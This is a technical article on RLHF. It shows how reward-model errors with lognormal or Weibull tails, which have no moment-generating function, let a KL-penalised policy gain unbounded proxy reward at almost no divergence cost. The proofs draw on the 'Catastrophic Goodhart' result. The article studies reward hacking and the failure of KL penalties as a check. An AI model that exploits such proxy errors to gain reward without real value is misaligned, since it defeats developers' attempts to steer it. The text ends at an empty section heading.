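# Lognormal, Weibull and other reward errors with finite moments but no moment-generating function

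## Reward error, the KL penalty and exponential tilting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its outputs. Developers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores each output, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model departs from its starting version. The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

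The protection that the KL penalty gives depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. Lognormal errors and some Weibull errors have finite moments of every order, but the KL penalty sets no upper limit on the score that a policy can gain from them.

### Learned rewards and their errors

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. Human labelers read four continuations of the same text and picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, rescaled its scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model toward higher scores.

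Error enters such a reward at several points. Members of the research team agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way comparisons, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of those on one summarization task. The trained summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers liked the results. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the reward model had learned to reward copying as well as quality.

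Write V for the true utility of an output, meaning its value by the standard the developers actually care about, and U for the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. The error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

Splitting the reward into V and X is a definition, so it assumes nothing. The assumptions are about the distribution of X over the starting model's outputs and any dependence between X and V. The same split applies when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives one training objective for both cases, which differ only in the source of the reward.

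### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The starting model is the base policy, written Q. A policy here is simply a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. If P is the trained policy, its KL divergence from the base policy is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the outputs that P produces. It equals zero when the two policies coincide and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

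Suppose there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and the base policy produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A trained policy that produces each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always produces B has a divergence of log 10, about 2.30 nats.

Training then aims to maximize

E[U] − β KL(P‖Q),

where E[U] is the expected proxy reward under P and β is a positive number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the trained policy near the base policy, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. One was to stop the policy from moving too far from the range of outputs where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers were judging style alone.

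Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments the team adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, to steer the divergence toward a target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much RLHF research as a study of how to use a "KL budget". Such a budget is a fixed upper limit on the divergence, and for a suitable β the penalized objective is its Lagrangian form, the standard way to replace a limit with a penalty.

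*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training recipes omit the KL penalty, but still treats the penalty as a common reference point. The paper also objects that a KL limit restricts how far the policy can move without correcting the faulty proxy.

### The tilted policy

The penalized objective has an explicit solution whenever a certain average is finite. Let Z be the average of exp(U/β) over outputs of the base policy. If Z is finite, define a new policy by

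P*(y) = Q(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Each output's new probability is its base probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score, divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. This operation is called exponential tilting, and θ = 1/β is the strength of the tilt.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that P* is the unique maximizer, with little more than algebra. For any policy P, the definition of P* gives

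log(P/P*) = log(P/Q) − U/β + log Z.

Averaging both sides over P turns the two log-ratios into KL divergences, and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[U] − β KL(P‖Q) = β log Z − β KL(P‖P*).

The left side is the objective. Only the last term on the right depends on P. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the right side is largest when P equals P*, and its maximum is β log Z. Physicists call P* the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

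In the two-output example, let A score 0 and B score 2, with β = 1. The weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, for B, so the tilted policy produces B about 45% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.90 and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.41, so its reward after the penalty is 0.49. The base policy gets 0.20, and a policy that always produces B gets 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. Halving β to 0.5 raises the tilted policy's probability of B to about 86%.

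The tilting factor depends on an output only through its score, so outputs with equal scores keep their relative odds. We can therefore ignore the texts and work with Q, the distribution of scores under the base policy. If the scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a tilt of strength θ shifts the mean to θ and leaves the variance unchanged, and the KL divergence is θ²/2. If the scores are exponential with mean 1, their density is exp(−u), and a tilt of ½ (β = 2) doubles the mean. At θ = 1 the factor exp(u) cancels the decay, so the weights have no finite total and no tilted policy exists. A maximizer therefore exists for exponential scores only when β is greater than 1.

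Townes (2024), in *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions*, defines a tilt only for values of θ at which the average of exp(θU) is finite. If U is nonnegative and has a heavy enough upper tail, only negative values of θ qualify. These tilt the distribution toward lower scores, whereas reward maximization requires a positive θ.

### Moments, tails and the moment-generating function

The n-th moment of X is the average of Xⁿ, so the first moment is the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it is finite exactly when the second moment is finite. An average can be infinite even when every value is finite, if large values do not become rare fast enough to offset their size.

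The tail function gives the probability that X exceeds x, for each x. For an exponential error with mean 1, it is exp(−x), so the chance of an error above 10 is about 1 in 22,000.

The moment-generating function (MGF) is the average of exp(θX), as a function of θ. It gets its name from the series exp(θX) = 1 + θX + θ²X²/2 + θ³X³/6 + …, because averaging each term gives a multiple of a moment of X. For positive θ, exp(θx) eventually exceeds any power of x as x grows, so if the MGF is finite at some positive θ, the upper tail can't make any moment infinite. But every term in the averaged series can be finite while their sum is infinite, which happens with lognormal and some Weibull errors because their moments grow too fast.

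An error is light-tailed if its MGF is finite for some θ above zero. If the MGF is infinite for every θ above zero, the error is heavy-tailed, which we shorten to "no MGF". The table below compares five standard families.

| Error | Tail function at large x | Finite moments | Positive θ with a finite MGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | roughly exp(−x²/2) | all | all |
| Exponential, rate λ | exp(−λx) | all | those below λ |
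| Lognormal, or Weibull with shape k below 1 | roughly exp(−(log x)²/2) for a standard lognormal; exp(−x^k) for the Weibull | all | none |
| Pareto, index a | proportional to x^(−a) | orders below a | none |

Pareto errors can have an infinite variance or fourth moment, which reveals their heavy tails. Lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull errors have finite moments of every order, as Gaussian errors do, but like Pareto errors they have no moment-generating function (MGF).

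Finite variance is not enough to make the KL penalty safe, in the sense of putting a finite limit on the proxy reward worth pursuing, and neither are finite moments of every order. Finite variance is easy to achieve, and the rescaling that Ziegler and colleagues used sets the variance of the proxy reward to 1 by construction. But the best attainable value of the objective is β log Z, where Z is the MGF of the proxy reward at θ = 1/β, and Z can be infinite even when every moment is finite.

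In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether controlling the KL divergence in RLHF can still secure good outcomes when the reward is wrong. They proved that under heavy-tailed error some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the base policy. They called this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trace it to how closely KL-based arguments depend on MGFs, which may not exist for reward scores.

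The penalty acts on the proxy reward U, whereas the table describes the error X. If X and the true utility V are independent, the MGF of U is the product of their MGFs, so if X has no MGF, U has none either, whatever the distribution of V. If they are dependent, extreme errors could in principle cancel extreme utilities and leave a light-tailed sum, a possibility that Kwa and colleagues mention and regard as unusual.

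### Finitely many outputs

No actual language model has a reward distribution that meets the definition of heavy-tailed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (word fragments), and in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues it wrote continuations 24 tokens long, which allows about 10¹¹³ continuations. Because this number is finite, one continuation has the highest score, so every moment is finite, the MGF is finite at every θ, and a tilted policy exists for every β. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

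The infinities come from an idealization, and how much they matter in practice depends on the scores that outputs can actually get. Suppose nearly all outputs score close to 0 and a single faulty output, with a base probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, scores u. After tilting, the faulty output has weight 10⁻⁵⁰ × exp(u/β), and all other outputs have a total weight of about 1. With β = 0.1, these weights are equal when u is about 11.5. The optimal policy produces the faulty output less than once in a million times if u is 10, but more than 99% of the time if u is 12.

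That calculation concerns the optimum, which a training run may never find. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled outputs, and that many samples from the base policy would almost certainly not include an output with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Training would have to reach it through intermediate outputs that are more likely under the base policy and score well enough to move the policy toward it.

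## Lognormal and Weibull errors and where they come from

A lognormal variable is the exponential of a Gaussian variable, and a Weibull variable is a power of an exponentially distributed variable. These descriptions make the moments easy to calculate and show how an ordinary operation can turn a light-tailed variable into one with no MGF.

### Densities, tails and moments

Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable. Then X = exp(μ + σZ) is lognormal, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln X, not of X itself. Its density at x > 0 is

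f(x) = exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (xσ√(2π)).

A lognormal variable X = exp(μ + σZ), where Z is standard normal, exceeds x exactly when Z exceeds z = (ln x − μ)/σ, so its tail function is the Gaussian tail probability at z. Lin (2018), in *Second order subexponential distributions with finite mean*, uses the standard approximation φ(z)/z for that probability, where φ is the Gaussian density. A standard lognormal (μ = 0, σ = 1) exceeds 100 about twice in a million draws, because this requires Z to exceed 4.6.

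A Weibull variable with shape k and unit scale has tail function exp(−x^k) for x ≥ 0 and density

f(x) = k x^(k−1) exp(−x^k).

If T is exponential with mean 1, then T^(1/k) has a Weibull distribution with shape k and scale 1, because it exceeds x exactly when T exceeds x^k. *Heavy-Tailed Phase-Type Distributions* (Bladt and Yslas, 2021) lists the Weibull among several distributions obtained by transforming an exponential variable. At shape ½ the variable is the square of an exponential, so it exceeds 100 as often as the exponential exceeds 10, about once in 22,000 draws.

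To find the lognormal moments, write Xⁿ = exp(nμ + nσZ) and average over the Gaussian density. The exponent then contains nσz − z²/2, which equals n²σ²/2 − (z − nσ)²/2. The second part is the exponent of a Gaussian density centered at nσ, which integrates to 1, and what remains is

E[Xⁿ] = exp(nμ + n²σ²/2).

For the Weibull, Xⁿ = T^(n/k), and its average is the integral of t^(n/k) exp(−t) from zero to infinity. That integral defines the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers, so

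E[Xⁿ] = Γ(1 + n/k).

Both expressions are finite for every n. At shape ½ the n-th Weibull moment is (2n)!, which gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 20. The standard lognormal has a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 4.67. The higher moments are much larger. The tenth is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for this Weibull and 5.2 × 10²¹ for the lognormal, compared with 3.6 million for an exponential with mean 1.

### Why the average of exp(θX) is infinite

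For any positive θ and any level x,

E[exp(θX)] ≥ exp(θx) P(X > x).

For θ > 0, exp(θX) is always positive, and it exceeds exp(θx) whenever X exceeds x. Its average is therefore at least exp(θx) P(X > x), so it can be finite only if this product stays bounded as x grows.

For the Weibull, the right side is exp(θx − x^k). If k is below 1, θx exceeds x^k once x passes θ^(−1/(1−k)), and the gap then grows without limit, so the MGF is infinite for every θ above zero. With shape ½ and θ = 0.1, the two terms are equal at x = 100, where the lower bound on the MGF is 1. The bound is about 490 million at x = 400 and about 5 × 10²⁹ at x = 1,000. A smaller θ moves the crossing to a larger x. With θ = 0.01 it is at x = 10,000, a level that X exceeds with probability exp(−100).

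The logarithm of the lognormal tail is roughly −(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²). The square of a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of x, so θx eventually exceeds the magnitude of this term too, for every σ and every positive θ. For the same reason, the lognormal tail is eventually heavier than any Weibull tail. When σ is small, θx may overtake only far out in the tail. For μ = 0, σ = 0.25 and θ = 1, this happens near x = 240, where ln x is about 22 standard deviations above the mean of ln X.

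The boundary case is shape 1, where the Weibull is the exponential distribution. Its MGF is 1/(1 − θ) for θ < 1 and infinite for θ ≥ 1. For shapes k above 1, x^k grows faster than θx, so the MGF is finite for every θ.

Rescaling the error does not restore a missing MGF. For any c > 0, the MGF of cX at θ is the MGF of X at cθ. If the MGF of X is infinite at every positive θ, it therefore stays infinite after the error is divided by its standard deviation.

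Tilting toward low values still works, because exp(θX) is at most 1 when θ is negative and X is nonnegative. Townes shows that the tilted distribution has an MGF. A tilt of strength −s multiplies the density by exp(−sx), so the tilted tail falls at least as fast as an exponential tail with rate s.

The direction of the large errors therefore matters. Suppose the proxy reward sometimes undervalues an output by a lognormal amount and never overvalues one. The error X is then either zero or minus a lognormal variable, and the average of exp(θX) is finite for every positive θ. Reward maximization tilts the distribution toward high rewards, which corresponds to positive θ. The MGF is infinite for every positive θ only when the error has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the proxy occasionally overvalues an output by a huge amount.

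### The same result from the moment series

The series for exp(θX) gives another view of the failure. When θ and X are both positive, every term in the series is positive, and this permits averaging term by term. If mₙ is the n-th moment,

E[exp(θX)] = Σ θⁿ mₙ / n!,

and the two sides are either both finite or both infinite.

Each term equals the previous term multiplied by θmₙ₊₁/((n+1)mₙ). For the exponential distribution this factor is always θ, so the series is geometric and converges only when θ is below 1. For the Weibull with shape ½ the factor is θ(4n + 2), which eventually exceeds 1 for every positive θ. *Moment Determinacy of Powers and Products of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Lin and Stoyanov, 2015) gives the recurrence mₙ₊₁ = exp(n + ½)mₙ for the standard lognormal, so the factor is θ exp(n + ½)/(n + 1), which grows almost exponentially.

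The terms can shrink for a long time before they start to grow. For example, a lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 0.25 has a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.26, and its n-th term at θ = 1 is exp(n²/32)/n!.

| n | Size of the n-th term |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 68 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ (the smallest) |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| 122 | 0.10 |
| 123 | 1.7 |
| 150 | 4 × 10⁴² |

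By the tenth term the running total has settled at about 2.911, and it stays there for roughly another hundred terms. This looks reasonable, because a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance has an MGF of 2.904 at θ = 1. Someone who stopped adding at n = 100 would wrongly conclude that the MGF was finite.

Averaging the series term by term is not valid for negative θ, so its divergence there does not show that the average of exp(θX) is infinite. At θ = −1 the terms have the same sizes as at θ = 1 but alternate in sign, so the series still diverges, although the average of exp(−X) is less than 1.

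### Powers and products of Gaussians

Raising a standard Gaussian variable Z to the power κ, while keeping its sign, gives a variable whose upper tail is Weibull-type with shape 2/κ. The result exceeds x when Z exceeds x^(1/κ), which has probability roughly exp(−x^(2/κ)/2). Squaring gives shape 1, with a finite MGF for θ below ½. Any power above 2 gives a shape below 1.

The cube of a standard normal variable Z has no moment-generating function. The average of exp(θZ³) is infinite for any θ > 0 because the integrand is proportional to exp(θz³ − z²/2), and the cubic term exceeds the quadratic one once z passes 1/(2θ). With θ = 0.1 this happens at five standard deviations. Z³ still has a variance of 15 and finite moments of every order.

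Zhang and colleagues, who use such a power transform to make training rewards heavy-tailed, give a more general bound. If the original score has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, its κ-th power is sub-Weibull with shape 2/κ, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Weibull with that shape. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) presents this class as an extension of the sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential classes.

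The sub-Weibull property limits only how heavy a tail can be. For shapes below 1, it therefore doesn't determine whether an MGF exists. A Gaussian variable and a Weibull variable with shape ½ both satisfy the definition for shape ½, but only the Gaussian has an MGF. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, write that the sub-Weibull property ensures an MGF, but this is true only for shapes of 1 and above. Their own definition, the generalized Weibull tail, also bounds the tail from below, which is enough to determine whether an MGF exists for every shape except 1.

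Products behave much like powers. Let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be independent standard Gaussians. With Z₁ held fixed, Z₁Z₂ is Gaussian with standard deviation |Z₁|, so the average of exp(θZ₁Z₂) over Z₂ is exp(θ²Z₁²/2). Averaging that over Z₁ gives

E[exp(θZ₁Z₂)] = 1/√(1 − θ²)

for θ between −1 and 1. The product of two Gaussians therefore keeps an MGF. Lin and Stoyanov give its density in terms of a Bessel function, which decays like exp(−x)/√x.

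With Z₃ included, the average of exp(θZ₁Z₂Z₃) is infinite for every positive θ. If Z₃ is held fixed, the average is the formula above with θZ₃ in place of θ, so it is finite only if |θZ₃| is below 1. But Z₃ has no upper limit, so there is always some chance that |Z₃| exceeds 1/θ, and those cases make the overall average infinite. At θ = 0.2, |Z₃| must be at least 5, which has a probability of about 6 in 10 million.

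This argument extends well beyond Gaussians. If a variable has a finite MGF only up to some limit, multiplying the variable by a random factor divides the limit by that factor, so an unbounded factor can make the limit arbitrarily small. Bladt and Yslas cite a general result that multiplying a phase-type variable by an independent, unbounded positive factor always leaves it without an MGF. Phase-type variables are a family of waiting times that includes the exponential.

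Vladimirova and colleagues also prove that when independent symmetric variables with generalized Weibull tails are multiplied, the reciprocal of the product's shape is the sum of the reciprocals of the factors' shapes. A Gaussian has shape 2, so the product of N independent Gaussians has shape 2/N. Lin and Stoyanov reach the same exponent for positive variables through a lower bound on the density of the product. For three half-normal factors (absolute values of Gaussians), the bound is proportional to exp(−1.5x^(2/3))/x².

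| Calculation | Main factor in the upper tail | Shape | Positive θ with a finite MGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of a Gaussian | exp(−x/2) | 1 | below ½ |
| Cube of a Gaussian | exp(−x^(2/3)/2) | 2/3 | none |
| Product of two Gaussians | exp(−x) | 1 | below 1 |
| Product of three Gaussians | exp(−1.5x^(2/3)) | 2/3 | none |
| Product of two exponentials | exp(−2√x) | ½ | none |
| Exponential of a Gaussian | exp(−(ln x)²/2) | heavier than any Weibull | none |

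The cube and the triple product have tails of the same shape, but large values of the product are rarer because three separate variables must be large at once. If the factors are exponential, a product of just two has no MGF.

### Many factors and exponentiated scores

The logarithm of a product of positive factors is the sum of their logarithms. If there are many independent factors and none dominates, this sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so the product is approximately lognormal. An error can therefore look lognormal if it compounds through many steps that each scale it up or down by a random percentage.

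The lognormal approximation to a product of many factors is good near the center of the distribution but gives little information about the far tail, which determines whether the MGF is finite. Suppose each of 20 factors is either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. The product is roughly lognormal over its usual range, but it can never exceed 1.1²⁰, about 6.7, so its MGF is finite at every θ. The product of N Gaussian factors has a Weibull far tail with shape 2/N, however large N is. A good lognormal fit to a compounded error is therefore weak evidence that the error has no MGF.

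Exponentiating a Gaussian score gives an exactly lognormal result. Converting log-odds into odds exponentiates the score, as does converting any score from a logarithmic scale back to the original scale. If the score's standard deviation σ is 1, each increase of one standard deviation multiplies the result by about 2.7.

A multiplicative mistake also makes the error depend on the true utility V. If the proxy reward is U = VM, where M is a random factor, then the error is X = V(M − 1), which scales with V. Results that assume X and V are independent do not cover this case.

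### Random deep networks

Reward models are deep neural networks, which multiply by weights at every layer. In a fully connected network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and then applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

*Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) studies Bayesian neural networks with a fixed input and random weights. It assumes that the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and that the activation function grows roughly linearly in at least one direction and no faster than linearly in either. The condition on the activation function allows ReLU but excludes bounded functions such as tanh. Each unit in the first layer is then Gaussian before activation, because it is a sum of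 fixed inputs multiplied by Gaussian weights, and each later layer multiplies by further Gaussian weights.

They proved that the n-th root of the n-th absolute moment of a unit in layer ℓ grows in proportion to n^(ℓ/2), as it does for a Weibull with shape 2/ℓ. (Their paper describes the tail by the reciprocal, ℓ/2.) The second layer is therefore the boundary case, and units from the third layer on have no MGF. They illustrated this by simulating a 100-layer ReLU network that narrowed from 1,000 units to 10, with 100,000 draws of the weights. The tails grew heavier with depth, in line with a theoretical shape of 0.02 at the last layer.

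The 2021 paper by Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard added the matching lower bound for ReLU networks of any finite width, and allowed weights with heavier-than-Gaussian tails. Its simulation used four layers of four units and a million draws of the weights. The estimated tails roughly followed the predicted shape parameters of 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2, though the researchers judged the fit by eye and set the height of each comparison line by hand.

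These findings are compatible with the known result that the units become Gaussian as the layers become infinitely wide. At any finite width, the far tail in layer ℓ has shape 2/ℓ, but as the width grows at a fixed depth, the tail departs from a Gaussian one only at increasingly rare values.

The limit is different when depth grows along with width. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li, Nica and Roy (2021) analyzed ReLU networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as depth and width tend to infinity at a fixed ratio. With random Gaussian weights, the output for a fixed input is then approximately a lognormal number multiplied by an independent Gaussian vector. This product has no MGF because averaging over the Gaussian part leaves the exponential of a squared lognormal, which has infinite mean since the square of a lognormal is also lognormal.

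The spread of the lognormal factor depends on the ratio of depth to width. For what Li and colleagues call a balanced network, with equal weight on the two paths and 100 layers of 100 units, their formula gives the logarithm of the factor a standard deviation of about 0.75. In simulations, networks with a tenth as many layers as units per layer departed noticeably from the infinite-width prediction. The result for standard residual networks depends on a conjecture, supported by simulation, that the direction of each layer's output is close to uniformly random. The result for balanced networks does not need this conjecture, because they randomize the sign inside each activation function. Li and colleagues credit Hanin and Nica with finding the lognormal behavior earlier in fully connected networks.

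*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the joint limit of large depth and width as largely open. It reviews a result for linear networks, which have no activation function. When depth and width both grow but depth grows more slowly, the logarithm of the output's length tends to a Gaussian distribution.

All of these results concern random weights, and none measures a trained reward model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that research on wide random networks almost always studies fixed inputs and random weights, whereas a particular network has fixed weights and varying inputs. Reward error under the base policy is the second case, because the reward model stays fixed while the outputs vary.

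This difference can reverse the conclusion. When the weights are fixed, each layer of a ReLU network can enlarge its input by at most a constant factor, plus a constant offset. The score therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the input, so Gaussian inputs produce scores with Gaussian-type tails at any depth. This limit does not apply to layers that multiply activations together.

Layer normalization weakens the link further, because it stops the heavy tails of earlier layers from carrying through. It rescales a layer's n values so that their average square is 1, so none can exceed √n. Gaussian weights applied to these bounded values give Gaussian-type tails again. Vladimirova and colleagues, however, remark that normalization has no influence on tail behavior.

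Training also changes the weights in ways that the assumptions rule out. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes research on the spectra of weight matrices, which show how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. At the start of training, the spectra match those of matrices with independent random entries. By the end, they are heavy-tailed, which reflects strong correlations among the weights. This pattern recurs across networks and datasets. However, a heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply heavy-tailed scores. Zhang and colleagues observe that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data.

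## Why the KL penalty does not bound the proxy reward

If the proxy reward U has no moment-generating function, the penalized objective has no maximum for any penalty coefficient β. A KL budget does not bound the expected proxy reward either, because a policy can raise it by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small.

### The Donsker–Varadhan identity

The formula β log Z for the best value of the objective, where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, is a case of the Donsker–Varadhan identity, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper by the two mathematicians. Let f be any function of the output for which exp(f) has a finite average under the base policy Q. Then

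log E_Q[exp(f)] = sup { E_P[f] − KL(P‖Q) },

where E_P and E_Q are averages under P and Q, and "sup" is the least upper bound over all policies P. Setting f = U/β and multiplying by β gives

sup { E_P[U] − β KL(P‖Q) } = β log E_Q[exp(U/β)].

The tilted policy attains the least upper bound if the average of |U| exp(U/β) is also finite, but this condition can fail in borderline cases. Suppose β = 1 and the scores have a density proportional to exp(−u)/(1 + u)² for u ≥ 0. Tilting cancels the exponential and leaves the density 1/(1 + u)², which integrates to 1 but has an infinite mean. The least upper bound is then about 0.91, and policies can come arbitrarily close to it, but none reaches it.

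The identity also holds when Z is infinite, in which case both sides are infinite. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) states it for any function f that is bounded below or above, which includes lognormal and Weibull rewards because they are never negative.

### Tilting with a capped reward

A short proof covers every reward with no MGF. Fix β, choose a cap T, and let R be the smaller of U and T. The average of exp(R/β) under the base policy is at most exp(T/β), so it is finite. Call it Z(T). A tilted policy P therefore exists for the capped reward, and the identity gives

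E_P[R] − β KL(P‖Q) = β log Z(T).

The real reward U is never smaller than R, so the same policy does at least as well on the real objective:

E_P[U] − β KL(P‖Q) ≥ β log Z(T).

As T grows, exp(R/β) rises to exp(U/β) for every output, so Z(T) rises to the average of exp(U/β), which is infinite. The objective therefore has no upper bound. The cap only defines the policies, and the objective still uses the uncapped reward.

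This proof holds for any β > 0, so raising β never gives the objective a maximum. If the scores are instead exponential with mean 1, the objective has a maximum of β log(β/(β − 1)) when β > 1, which is about 1.39 at β = 2.

For Weibull scores with shape ½, a simple policy shows the failure. It produces only outputs that score above T, in the same proportions as the base policy. Its KL divergence is log(1/P(U > T)) = √T, so its objective exceeds T − β√T. With β = 10, this lower bound is 200 at T = 400 and 9,000 at T = 10,000, whereas the base policy has an expected score of 2. With β = 100, the bound is zero at T = 10,000 but 20,000 at T = 40,000. With a larger β, outputs must score higher to outweigh the penalty, and the base policy produces such outputs less often, but it produces some for every β.

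### The limit that light tails provide

Light-tailed rewards do have a limit. In an appendix, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, derive one for sub-Gaussian rewards. A reward with mean μ under the base policy is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ,

log E_Q[exp(λ(U − μ))] ≤ σ²λ²/2.

Applying the Donsker–Varadhan identity to λ(U − μ) shows that, for every policy P and every positive λ,

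E_P[U] − μ ≤ σ²λ/2 + KL(P‖Q)/λ.

The best choice of λ turns the right side into σ√(2 KL(P‖Q)). For example, a divergence of at most 0.02 nats limits the gain to 0.2σ, and this limit shrinks to zero as the allowed divergence does. Subtracting β KL(P‖Q) and maximizing over the divergence shows that the penalized objective cannot exceed μ + σ²/(2β). Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ reach both limits.

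If U has no MGF, the derivation fails at its first step because the average of exp(λ(U − μ)) is infinite for every positive λ. The inequality then gives no finite bound on the gain.

### A large gain at almost no KL cost

The policy that always scores above T has a KL divergence that grows with T, so a KL budget would rule it out for large T. Kwa and colleagues avoid this with a policy that scores above T only rarely. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, every target M and every positive ε, there is a distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε. Their definition of heavy-tailed requires exp(ax) P(U > x) to tend to infinity for every positive a, which is slightly stronger than having no MGF. Lognormals and Weibulls with shape below one satisfy it.

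We shift the scores so that the base policy's mean is zero, then choose a desired gain c and a level t above c. The base policy scores above t with probability p. The new distribution gives scores above t a total probability of c/t and all other scores the remaining 1 − c/t. The relative odds within each group stay the same, so the probability of each score above t is multiplied by (c/t)/p, and the probability of every other score by (1 − c/t)/(1 − p).

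Let m₊ be the base policy's average score among outputs above t, and m₋ its average among the others. The change moves probability c/t − p from the lower group to the upper one, so the mean rises by

(c/t − p)(m₊ − m₋).

When c/t exceeds p, the rise is more than c − tp, because m₊ is above t and m₋ is below zero. Since the mean is finite, tp goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is eventually at least about c.

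The ratio of new to old probabilities takes only two values, so the KL divergence has just two terms:

(c/t) log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)).

The second term is close to −c/t, so it vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t) log(1/p). Because Q is heavy-tailed, for any a > 0, p exceeds exp(−at) for all large enough t. Then log(1/p) is below at, so the first term is below ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence tends to zero while the gain stays near c or above.

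The table gives the KL divergence in nats for c = 1, using both terms. The scores are unshifted, and the mean rises by 1.00 to 1.23 in every case.

| Base policy's scores | t = 100 | t = 10⁴ | t = 10⁶ | Main term of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape ½ | 0.044 | 0.0090 | 0.00099 | 1/√t |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.075 | 0.0035 | 0.00008 | (log t)²/(2t) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 1 |
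| Gaussian, variance 1 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 | t/2 |

The policy produces a high score once in every t outputs, and each one contributes roughly log(1/p) nats, so the KL divergence is about log(1/p)/t. This shrinks toward zero as t grows if log(1/p) grows more slowly than t. For the Weibull, log(1/p) is √t, so making t a hundred times larger multiplies the nats per high score by ten but makes high scores a hundred times rarer, and the KL divergence falls about tenfold. For the lognormal, log(1/p) grows roughly as the square of log t, which is slower still. For the exponential, it equals t, so the KL divergence stays about constant. For the Gaussian, it is about t²/2, so the KL divergence rises with t.

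At t = 100, the lognormal requires more KL divergence than the other heavy-tailed case because its scores exceed 100 less often. The two tails cross near t = 470, and beyond that the lognormal requires less.

For light-tailed scores, this construction uses more KL divergence than necessary. Exponential tilting achieves the same gain of 1 with a KL divergence of 0.31 nats for the exponential and 0.50 nats for the Gaussian. These are the smallest values any policy can achieve for that gain, whereas the heavy-tailed scores have no such minimum.

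The gain can also tend to infinity while the KL divergence tends to zero. If the policy gives scores above t a total probability of t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, then for the Weibull with shape ½ the gain is about t^0.2 and the KL divergence is about t^(−0.3). At t = 10¹⁰, the gain is about 100 and the divergence about 0.001 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the same exponent to illustrate their theorem with a Student t-distribution, which has a power-law tail.

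These policies depend on outputs that the base policy almost never produces. The base policy's outputs score above t with probability about 10⁻⁴³ for both the Weibull at t = 10⁴ and the lognormal at t = 10⁶, and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ for the Weibull at t = 10⁶. A real language model has finitely many outputs, so the table applies to it only for values of t that some output's score reaches.

### Infinite expected reward at a finite KL divergence

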